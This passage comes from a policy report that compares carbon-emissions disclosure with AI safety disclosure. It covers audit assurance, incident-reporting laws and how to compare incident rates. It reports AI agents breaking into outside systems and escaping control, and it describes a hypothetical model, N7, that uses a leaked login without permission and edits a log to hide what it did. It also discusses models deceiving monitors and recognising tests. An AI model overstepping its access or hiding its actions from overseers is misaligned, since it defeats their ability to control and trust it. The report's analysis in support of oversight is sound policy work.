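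Finding several organisations with the right skills is the harder problem. A reviewer who can judge research speed may know little about viruses, and a second reviewer must be independent of the first. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Regulators could begin by requiring AAL-1 reviews of only the most capable models, and let specialist groups share a review, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

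Adding reviewers also adds places from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved, who use code names.

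Reviewers can also work on the developer's premises and equipment, as six METR employees now do. This keeps the data inside the company, but it could let the developer see what the reviewers look at. The law should forbid the developer from using what it learns this way to influence the review.

### False confidence from a weak audit

Suppose 20 percent of risk reports contain a serious flaw, and reviewers never reject a sound report. The more of the flawed reports reviewers catch, the more a pass should reassure readers.

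| Flaws the review catches | Reports with a serious flaw, among those that pass |
|---|---|
| No review | 20% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

A weak review barely lowers the risk, but a developer could still advertise that its model passed. If that led the developer to release the model sooner, the review could do more harm than good. Naming the level of assurance helps only if people read it, so regulators should also stop developers from calling a model "independently verified" without stating the level beside that claim.

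A second reviewer who independently caught half the flaws would reduce the 11 percent to about 6 percent. The improvement would be much smaller if both reviewers relied on the same file from the developer, because they would tend to miss the same things. Requests from outsiders can also prompt a company to recheck its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling test transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set its own search had missed, containing a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real system.

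## Reporting AI safety incidents

Anthropic's own search had missed the fourth break-in, and no rule set a minimum for how hard it had to look. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical incidents, but they decide how thorough to be. The incident laws also define reportable events too narrowly to cover many of the failures that worried governments in 2026.

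### What counts in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
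- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the deception category clearly covers an event that harms nobody. If thieves copied a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was later hurt.

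New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's definitions and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, uses the same wording for deception. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The EU Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

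| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August |
| Who reports | Any frontier developer | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
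| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| What becomes public | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

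SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but it sets no fine for those with revenue below $500 million that fail to report.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York's lawmakers had extended the reporting duty to incidents a company reasonably believes have occurred, so a company could not wait until it was certain.

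California's reporting form has to cover only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York's has to cover the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. Neither law requires the developer to state the cause, how it found the problem, or what it has fixed. The EU Code calls for much more, including an analysis of the cause, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end.

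### One event under three sets of rules

Suppose N7, the internal model of the fictional developer Northlight, is doing a routine software job on 7 December 2026. It finds a login that an employee left in a file and uses it to start 30 experiments that nobody requested. A monitoring program raises an alarm after 20 minutes, and an engineer stops the model. Nobody is harmed and no data leaves the company.

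Northlight doesn't have to report this event anywhere. The table below shows how that would change if the facts were a little worse but still involved no injuries. The New York column applies to events from January.

| Event | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 uses the login, and an engineer stops it | No | No | No |
| N7 also edits a log to hide what it did | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same test | Probably not, because there is no serious harm |
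| N7 breaks into another company's server and copies files | No, unless it also deceived Northlight as above | Same | Probably, within 5 days under the Code |
| A thief copies N7's weights | No | No | Probably, within 5 days under the Code |

Even the EU answers are uncertain, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and Northlight has not released N7. A developer that hasn't signed the Code would also have no fixed deadline for reporting an incident.

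Whether the edited log is reported depends largely on the developer's judgement. Northlight could argue that N7 was only trying to finish a job and that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. A more cautious company might report the same event. If Northlight decided to report it, California would get the report by 22 December. If the event happened a month later, on 7 January, New York would get a report by 10 January and California by 22 January.

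California has already faced a case like the one in the third row. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the state concluded that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Yet the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives developers with poor monitoring more time to report.

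Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The agencies' November report recommended wider incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown. These were proposals, so the narrow definition still applied in early December.

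### What the public has learned so far

None of the three regimes has yet produced a public count of incidents. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce yearly summaries that anonymise and combine incidents. The first may contain very little. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, but if the others resemble the Hugging Face break-in, developers didn't have to report most of them.

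Investigations have produced more information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet tested either side's account.

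The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in October in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the agency sought testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Such an investigation can obtain records that a company wouldn't volunteer. But the agency chooses whom to ask and may keep the answers confidential, so the public can't use them to compare developers.

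Public databases fill part of the gap, mostly from news coverage. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and links each incident to published reports. The OECD's incident monitor finds events by automatically searching news articles. Both work best for visible harms, such as a faked video of a politician or a crash involving a driverless car. An event like N7's would not appear in either unless someone leaked it.

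Trends in these databases are also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, which used the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. More people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, so the rise doesn't show that the average system had become less safe. If 1,000 incidents occurred in each of two years, but the press covered 15 percent in the first year and 23 percent in the second, the database would record a 53 percent rise.

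The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, could make incident records easier to combine. It lists 29 items for describing an incident, including details of the harm and the AI system involved, and a report must include seven of them. It also covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. But no company has to report under the framework, so events can still go unreported.

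### Four days from a company's own decision

US rules on disclosing cyberattacks are a closer precedent than carbon accounting for reporting events that a company would rather not publicise. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

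The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the intrusion. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no fixed number of days for this. A company that found an intrusion on 1 March and reasonably took three weeks to assess it could report at the end of the month and still comply.

Companies soon disagreed about how to use the rule. In January 2024, Microsoft used the form's section for material incidents to report that hackers had read senior staff's emails. It added that the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it hadn't yet decided whether the attack was likely to affect its finances. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing a few days later. That May, a senior SEC official asked companies to put such reports in a different section, so that investors could tell which incidents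 a company considered material.

Other companies had erred in the opposite direction. In October 2024 the SEC fined Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast for playing down intrusions connected to the hack of SolarWinds, a software supplier. Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two intrusions into its own systems. These cases show that well-advised companies can interpret an open-ended test very differently. However, the disclosures predated the 2023 rule, and the cases are too few to establish how often companies misjudge materiality.

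Investor materiality would be a particularly poor trigger for reporting AI incidents, because most of the harm may fall on people other than investors. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue paid $20 million to clean up after a model attacked a hospital, the cost would be 0.04 percent of its revenue. Investors might reasonably disregard an incident that would matter to patients. SB 53 avoids the investor test but still leaves the developer to judge whether deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

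### Forty incidents or eight

Even if companies reported every incident, readers couldn't compare the totals fairly without knowing how much activity each total covered. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be 0.8 percent of 10,000 test runs but only 0.0008 percent of 10 million.

Suppose Developer A reports 40 incidents in 2 billion sessions, and Developer B reports 8 in 100 million. A has five times as many incidents, but its rate is 20 per billion sessions and B's is 80.

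The gap widens if the companies search differently. If A examines every session and B examines a random tenth, B found its 8 incidents in only 10 million sessions. That suggests a rate of 800 per billion, or about 80 incidents in total. The calculation is:

estimated rate = incidents found ÷ (sessions × share examined × share of incidents the check detects)

The last term matters because a monitor can miss incidents in the sessions it examines. If B's monitor catches only half the incidents in those sessions, the estimated rate doubles to 1,600.

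The estimate also depends on B choosing the sessions it examines at random. If B examines the tenth of its sessions that look most dangerous, and all its incidents happen in those, its true rate is 80 per billion, and scaling up would overstate that rate tenfold. A developer therefore has to publish how it chose the sessions as well as how many it examined.

A session is also a crude unit. One might be a single question and another a task that takes an AI agent all afternoon. If A's sessions last one minute on average and B's last 30, most of the difference disappears:

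| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 40 | 8 |
| Sessions | 2 billion | 100 million |
| Incidents per billion sessions | 20 | 80 |
| Adjusted for share examined | 20 | 800 |
| Total hours of use | 33 million | 50 million |
| Adjusted incidents per million hours | 1.2 | 1.6 |

B's rate is 40 times A's by one measure and a third higher by the other. Incidents per hour is probably the better measure for agents that work alone for long periods, while incidents per session may suit a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to a single question. Developers should publish both, and report internal use separately from customers' use, because internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems.

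Small counts add further uncertainty. Even if B had examined every session perfectly, 8 incidents would be consistent with a long-run rate of about 35 to 158 per billion. A rise from 8 incidents one year to 11 the next would be weak evidence that the long-run rate had increased.

### Events that trigger a report

An incident law should name events that a developer can recognise without first estimating catastrophic risk. The developer would have to notify the regulator confidentially of each serious event, then publish an account of it. Both deadlines below run from the day the developer first has good reason to suspect the event.

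| Event | Confidential notice | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury involving a model, or an immediate danger of either | 24 hours | 30 days |
| A model enters outside computers without permission, or someone steals its weights | 72 hours | 60 days |
| A model disables, evades or deceives a safety control, other than in a test designed to provoke this | 72 hours | 60 days |
| Near miss: a model attempts one of these and fails, or a safeguard fails without harm | Quarterly log | Quarterly count by type |

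The N7 event would be a near miss, because the model used a login without permission but only inside the company. If the model had also edited the log, Northlight would have to notify the regulator by 10 December and publish an account by 5 February. The exception for planned tests would no longer apply if a model affected anyone outside the test, as Claude Mythos 5 did during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise.

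Reporting rules should cover near misses because serious harm is rare and each case may have several causes. If one in 200 unauthorised actions harms someone, a regulator that receives only reports of harm would miss the 199 others, which might show which controls are failing. The EU Code covers near-miss data only where the near misses may be connected to a serious incident. A quarterly log would give regulators this data earlier, without a separate notice for each near miss.

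The developer should also report how much its models were used and how well it searched. To measure detection, an outside reviewer could plant records of known misconduct among real ones and count how many the monitor flags. Northlight's public entry for the last quarter of 2026, assuming N7 did edit the log, might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Internal use | 4 million agent sessions, 2 million hours |
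| Search | Automatic checks on every session; staff also read a random 20,000 |
| Detection test | Monitor caught 45 of 60 planted cases |
| Serious events | 1: N7 used a login without permission and edited a log |
| Near misses | 9: 6 uses of a login without permission, 3 failed safeguards |
| How Northlight found them | Monitor 7, staff 2, outsider 1 |
| Cause and repair | Logins left in shared files; removed by 14 December |
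| Corrections | First notice gave 30 unrequested experiments; the correct number is 34 |

The monitor caught 75 percent of the planted cases, so its 7 detections suggest that about 9 events occurred. That is close to the 10 that Northlight found by all routes. The estimate would be too low if real misconduct were harder to spot than the planted kind.

Outside reports matter because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. SB 53 lets the public report critical incidents but only requires the state to review reports from developers. Developers should have to investigate credible outside reports and reply by a deadline, as under the US programme for third-party methane alerts.

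Staff also need a protected channel for reporting incidents. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain disclosures and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal process, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. But those protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who saw N7's edited log might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An incident law should protect any employee or contractor who reports a listed event in good faith.

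Developers should have to correct mistakes in their incident reports. Both state laws allow a developer to amend its first report but don't require it, so an early underestimate can go uncorrected. A 72-hour notice will often contain mistakes, and developers will be more willing to send one quickly if they can correct it without a penalty. The public version should show the old figure next to the new one, as a restated carbon inventory should.

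### Punishing the developer that looks hardest

A developer that improves its monitoring will report more incidents. If B examined 20 percent of its sessions instead of 10, it would expect to find 16 incidents instead of 8, and journalists could report that its failures had doubled. If B also published the share it examined, readers could see that the estimated rate was still 800 per billion.

Legal risk is harder to remove. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that a developer that had never counted would have had no figure to give. The state had good reason to investigate, but if every admitted near miss can become evidence in a lawsuit, developers will have a reason to look for incidents less or record fewer of them.

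Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots and others, and removed their names. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly bar fines based only on a near miss that the developer reported on time, while keeping full liability for harm and adding heavy fines for concealment. Because aviation reports are voluntary, their totals don't measure how common a problem is. AI developers should therefore be required to submit their logs, and should receive the protection if they do so promptly.

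Reports can also help attackers. An account of how N7 bypassed a control might help someone get another model to do the same, and a regulator's collection of unpublished weaknesses would attract hackers. California's legislature gave similar reasons for exempting incident reports from public records requests.

That justifies delaying some details, but not withholding every report indefinitely. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Northlight could disclose within 60 days that N7 had edited a log, and describe the method only after it and other developers had fixed the weakness. If the repair took longer, the regulator could extend the delay for the method alone. The regulator should store the technical details separately from the notices and restrict access to those details. Anonymous yearly totals are a weaker compromise, because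 readers can't learn which controls failed or whether a particular developer is improving.

More reports would also take more work to sort. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early. The quarterly log would help, since only serious events would need attention within days. A regulator could compare near misses across companies and warn all of them when the same failure appeared in several logs, which no developer could do with its own records alone.

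## What the cases share and where AI differs from carbon

Most of the disputed carbon figures complied with the standard the company was using. The table sorts the main cases by where the problem arose and the type of fault. Gujarat's audits concerned factory pollution rather than carbon, but they are the only case here in which researchers demonstrated widespread false reporting.

| Case | Where the trouble arose | Within the rules? | Main kind of fault |
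|---|---|---|---|
| Oil fields that a partner operates | Boundary | Yes | Permitted choice |
| Clean-electricity certificates | Method | Yes | Permitted choice |
| Technology companies' scope 3 totals | Boundary and data | Mostly | Permitted choice, plus honest uncertainty about suppliers |
| Forest credits | Method and check | Every project passed its audit | Permitted choice of baseline; some deliberate exaggeration possible |
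| Methane leaks | Data | Mostly | Honest uncertainty that companies had little reason to reduce |
| First reports under California's SB 253 | Check | Yes | Permitted choice |
| Gujarat's factory audits | Check | No | Deception by auditors |
| AI test scores | Method | No common rules exist | Permitted choice |
| AI models that only staff use | Boundary | Yes | Permitted choice |
| Anthropic's "factor of 2" statement | Check | No finding of a breach | Honest uncertainty, missing from the public version |
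| OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in | Data | Below SB 53's threshold; other claims in court | Disputed |

There were exceptions, such as the scope 3 figures that fell short of the GHG Protocol's minimum. But Glenk's review of the field, *Corporate Carbon Accounting* (2025), also blames discretion more than dishonesty. Companies can bias their totals by picking favourable boundaries and emission factors, but Glenk found no documented case of managers manipulating emissions, for example by cherry-picking factors.

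That is weak evidence of honesty, because few people have checked closely. More than half of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed emissions over the past decade sought outside verification, and the auditor gave only limited assurance in about 90 percent of those cases.

Still, a law against false statements would have changed few of these figures, and rules that narrowed companies' choices would have changed more. Neither would help much when a company is honestly uncertain, since no rule can make it know what its suppliers emitted. In those cases, a range and a label showing the number's source are more useful than a penalty.

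### Lessons that others have drawn

Saeri and colleagues describe climate reporting as moving from inconsistent voluntary reports to systematic measurement by researchers, then to a common framework, and then to a legal duty. They place AI at the start of this sequence. They also propose three tiers of reporting, partly modelled on the carbon scopes. Every large company would report on a few common risks and add others according to its sector and its role in AI. A bank would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is a bank, and on risks from interacting AI agents if it deploys them.

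In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, climate finance adviser Dan Firger draws lessons from climate finance's failures: frameworks spread beyond financial risk into wider social questions, which contributed to a political backlash, and overlapping initiatives confused investors. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) instead draw their lessons on incident reporting from cybersecurity.

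The more specific parallels are new inferences from the carbon cases. They include a register that names excluded models, a reference test score reported beside the highest one, old results recalculated after a threshold changes, reviewers assigned as in Gujarat, and incident counts published with a description of how the incidents were searched for. AI researchers have proposed some similar measures for other reasons, and Brundage and colleagues draw theirs partly from financial auditing.

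### How well the rules transfer

AI differs from carbon in ways that affect most of these rules. The verdicts below are also inferences.

| Difference | Survives | Needs changing | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk has no common unit and doesn't add up | Register of models; separate score for each capability | Limits on exclusions must consider capability as well as size | One total; a percentage target for cutting risk |
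| Outsiders can't see internal use | Duty to answer credible outside reports | Detection needs reviewers and protected staff inside the company | Relying on outside detection alone |
| Models may recognise tests | Publishing test conditions | Repeat checks must use different evidence | Treating two similar tests as confirmation |
| Some details help attackers | Publishing conclusions and what is withheld | Full methods go only to regulators and reviewers | Letting any reader reproduce a result |
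| There are few frontier developers | Assigned reviewers, paid from a levy | Incident summaries must name the developer | Industry averages as a benchmark |
| Models change within months | Showing old and new results together | Reports follow releases and major changes, not the calendar | A fixed base year |
| One rare event can outweigh the average | Incident rates as a check on safeguards | Repeat reviews always include the most capable model | A clean record as proof of low risk |

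A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a company can add its emissions into a meaningful total. Expected harms from AI could also be added if anyone could estimate them, but Saeri and colleagues note that many AI risks have not yet materialised, so they have no base rates. Probabilities are harder to combine than tonnes because the result depends on how the risks are related. If one model has a 3 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe this year and another has a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9 percent if the risks are independent. It could be as low as 3 percent if the second model would enable a catastrophe only when the first did.

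Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests counting computing power, because cloud companies already meter and bill it. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For example, a run that used 100 units might require 80 permits from a careful developer and 150 from a careless one.

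Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their work to stay below the thresholds. The discount also depends on safety evaluations, so a developer could save money by testing under favourable conditions, and any weakness in the tests would affect the permit price. Computing power is better suited to deciding which models a developer has to list than to measuring how dangerous they are.

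Outsiders can check carbon claims more easily than AI safety claims, but the difference is smaller for carbon figures that nobody can measure directly. A commenter on the forum post *Beware safety washing* argued that outsiders can look at a company's emissions but can't say objectively that it is doing AI safety wrong. The point about emissions holds for a leaking well, but much less for scope 3 emissions or avoided deforestation. A company's internal use of an AI model resembles those harder cases. An aircraft can find an open tank hatch without the company's permission, but outsiders have no similar way to count the experiments a model ran overnight.

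Even when a model is public, outsiders can learn little from it about how its developer made it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so questioning the model can't establish whether the developer described the training data truthfully. Any check may have to start with complaints from data workers or suppliers.

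Repeat checks like Gujarat's are less reliable for a model that recognises tests, because a second tester who gives it the same test may repeat the first tester's mistake. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but 2 percent of tests. Two failures in 100 test runs would give a 95 percent range of about 0.2 to 7 percent for its failure rate, and 200 failures in 10,000 runs would give 1.7 to 2.3 percent. More runs would make the wrong estimate look more certain, so the second tester should also examine records of real use.

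Secrecy is less of a problem for carbon than for AI, since publishing a tonnage doesn't help anyone pollute. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that disclosure schemes must protect sensitive information about models from adversaries. The GHG Protocol expects third parties to be able to reproduce a result, but for AI this expectation can therefore apply only to authorised reviewers. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can still acknowledge a weakness without describing its defences, and that confidential reports should add to public ones rather than replace them.

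Far too many companies report emissions for anyone to examine them all closely, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could know each one well. The small number also makes incidents harder to report anonymously, because a summary that combines five companies' incidents either hides what happened or lets readers guess which company was involved.

The speed of AI development is a disadvantage for setting disclosure standards. The GHG Protocol's revision is due to take about three years from working draft to final standard. A developer that released a model every three months would release about a dozen in that time.

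The most serious difference is that much of the expected harm from AI can come from rare events. Suppose Developer A's models cause 100 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, a total of $100 million. Developer B's models cause no incidents in a typical year, but each year they have a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. B's expected harm is $1 billion a year, ten times A's, yet B has about a 90 percent chance of going a decade without an incident.

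Methane emissions also have extreme values, but large leaks are common enough for a survey to find some. For AI, the evidence on extremes is mostly opinion. In a survey used by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. A developer therefore has to make a separate argument about the worst case in its risk report, whatever its incident rate.

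### Financial accounting as a rival model

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, looks to financial accounting instead of carbon accounting. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) recounts how American accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" after the 1929 stock market crash, based on methods businesses already used. Laws in 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to register and publish regular accounts, but left the details to accountants. A single standard-setting body took over in 1973. Auditors with privileged access check the accounts, and investors scrutinise the published results.

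O'Reilly would follow the same order for AI, registering systems now, collecting the measures developers already use to manage them, and later turning the best into standards. *One Year Later* says in its foreword that the project "didn't get very far initially" with a standard language. The project has since turned to the logs and dashboards that technology companies keep for their own use, which regulators and auditors could also examine. These records would give reviewers a better starting point than a report written for them, provided they could check that the logs were complete.

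Financial accounting also has a stated purpose, to help investors decide where to put their money, and a definition of control that assigns each asset to one company. Glenk finds both missing from the GHG Protocol. Without such a definition, companies can each deny responsibility for the same emissions. Cement makers that burn waste as fuel often leave out the emissions, arguing that an incinerator would have burned the waste anyway, while incinerator operators reply that they no longer burn it. An AI developer and a customer who modifies its model could blame each other in the same way, so a disclosure law should name one of them as responsible for each safeguard.

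Kaplan and Ramanna propose keeping ledgers of emissions, in which each company would pass the emissions in its products to its customers, much as it passes on costs. A generator's 20 tonnes would move with the electricity and be counted in one place, instead of appearing in several companies' scopes. The World Resources Institute's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* argues that such ledgers can't replace the GHG Protocol, though the institute helped found the Protocol and so has an interest in the answer.

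Neither kind of ledger suits AI risk, because a developer has no quantity, such as tonnes of carbon, to pass on. Registration, access for auditors and a clear purpose would transfer much better. AI disclosure should not copy the way companies pay for carbon audits, because they choose and pay their own auditors, as they do in financial auditing.

### Insurers and investors

Tomei (2025) proposes governing AI partly through markets, using insurance, certification, buyers' standards and investors' checks, all based on standardised disclosure. An insurer that charged careless developers more would give them a reason to improve before a regulator acted.

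Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to price. If a developer wants cover for a $10 billion loss and the insurer can't tell a yearly chance of 0.1 percent from 1 percent, the fair premium before costs could be $10 million or $100 million a year. Insurance seems more promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from faulty software. A developer also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to insure against damage far greater than its assets.

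Investor disclosure has a similar limit. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit, would put AI disclosures into existing financial and sustainability reports. Companies would disclose only what is material to the report's users, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. The draft covers effects on society as well as on profits, but it leaves the company to judge what is material.

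Firger argues for building the case on financial risk, which is more likely to survive a political backlash. That makes sense for persuading investors, but Saeri and colleagues found that companies tend to neglect risks whose harms fall on others. Among the 100 largest companies, 4 percent acknowledged the risk of dangerous AI capabilities, and none acknowledged the risk of developers racing each other at the expense of safety. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites research finding that companies often played down climate and cybersecurity risks in their filings until regulators forced them to be more open. For dangerous capabilities, a fixed list of required fields is safer than requiring companies to disclose only what is financially material.

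### Broad principles or detailed rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should begin with broad duties, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and add detailed rules as knowledge improves. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Developers also know more than regulators about which precautions work, and a rule that required one method would discourage them from inventing a better one.

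Their proposal depends on close oversight, perhaps with officials working permanently in developers' offices. Without such oversight, companies using the GHG Protocol could satisfy the principle of completeness inside a boundary they had chosen. Oversight was also lacking in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Two outside commentators rejected OpenAI's defence that the wording was ambiguous, but the Midas Project noted that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

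Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators can already specify the categories of information developers must report. This suggests that regulators could set detailed rules for what developers report and broader duties for how they make models safe. Requiring developers to report the number of test attempts, for example, doesn't stop anyone from designing a better test.

### Whether to standardise early

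O'Reilly wrote in the original essay that it was "too early to establish the standards themselves", and the history of carbon accounting partly supports that caution. *From green goals to black ink* (Tsai, 2025) argues that the GHG Protocol, designed two decades ago for broad corporate disclosure, is badly suited to the enforceable trade rules that now require carbon figures. Its reliance on estimates and industry averages matters more when money depends on the result. An early AI standard could likewise keep attention on whatever was easy to test in 2026.

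The counterargument is that waiting also leads to a standard, but one that nobody designed for legal use. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *From Corporate Standard to Climate Policy*, the GHG Protocol filled a gap left by policymakers who had not agreed on how to measure emissions, and governments later wrote it into law. Companies' own model cards, which California and New York already accept, could become the legal standard in the same way.

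Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warn that early design choices can shape policy for a long time. They want a way to replace a measure as well as update its threshold. Firger argues that climate finance needed decades of groundwork, that there won't be as much time for AI, and that starting imperfectly is better than waiting to get it right.

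The reply is stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. Model names, dates, access, test conditions and exclusions will probably remain useful however the technology changes. Particular tests and danger thresholds may not, so they need a fixed review date. The old version should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Otherwise, companies could escape a rule they disliked by delaying the revision.

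### Disclosure in place of stronger measures

Some critics doubt that disclosure is the right tool. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in rules on AI training data: the required information often doesn't serve the stated goal, regulators struggle to check it, and publishing it may not change what developers do. They draw on older research. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws produce. Fung and colleagues studied 18 transparency policies and found that poor information and loopholes often made them ineffective or counterproductive. Zalnieriute warned of "transparency-washing", in which openness gives technology companies the appearance of reform.

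The carbon evidence partly answers the third objection, since compulsory reporting probably cut emissions at industrial sites by several percent. But governments have also gone beyond reporting. The EU's carbon market caps emissions and makes polluters hold permits, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Cheaper renewable power and other policies contributed to that fall, so it doesn't measure the effect of the cap alone, but it does show how much more governments were willing to do once they had emissions figures they could use to enforce limits.

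For AI, the stronger measures would include licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm it causes. Liability alone has the same weakness as insurance against very large losses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) combines liability with disclosure, proposing a legal duty of care that requires developers to document their safety practices and show them to independent reviewers.

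A licensing authority would also need comparable test scores, and a court would need incident records, so most of the disclosure rules would remain useful under either system. Disclosure alone doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, so a developer could publish an accurate card showing that its model was dangerous and start selling it the same day.
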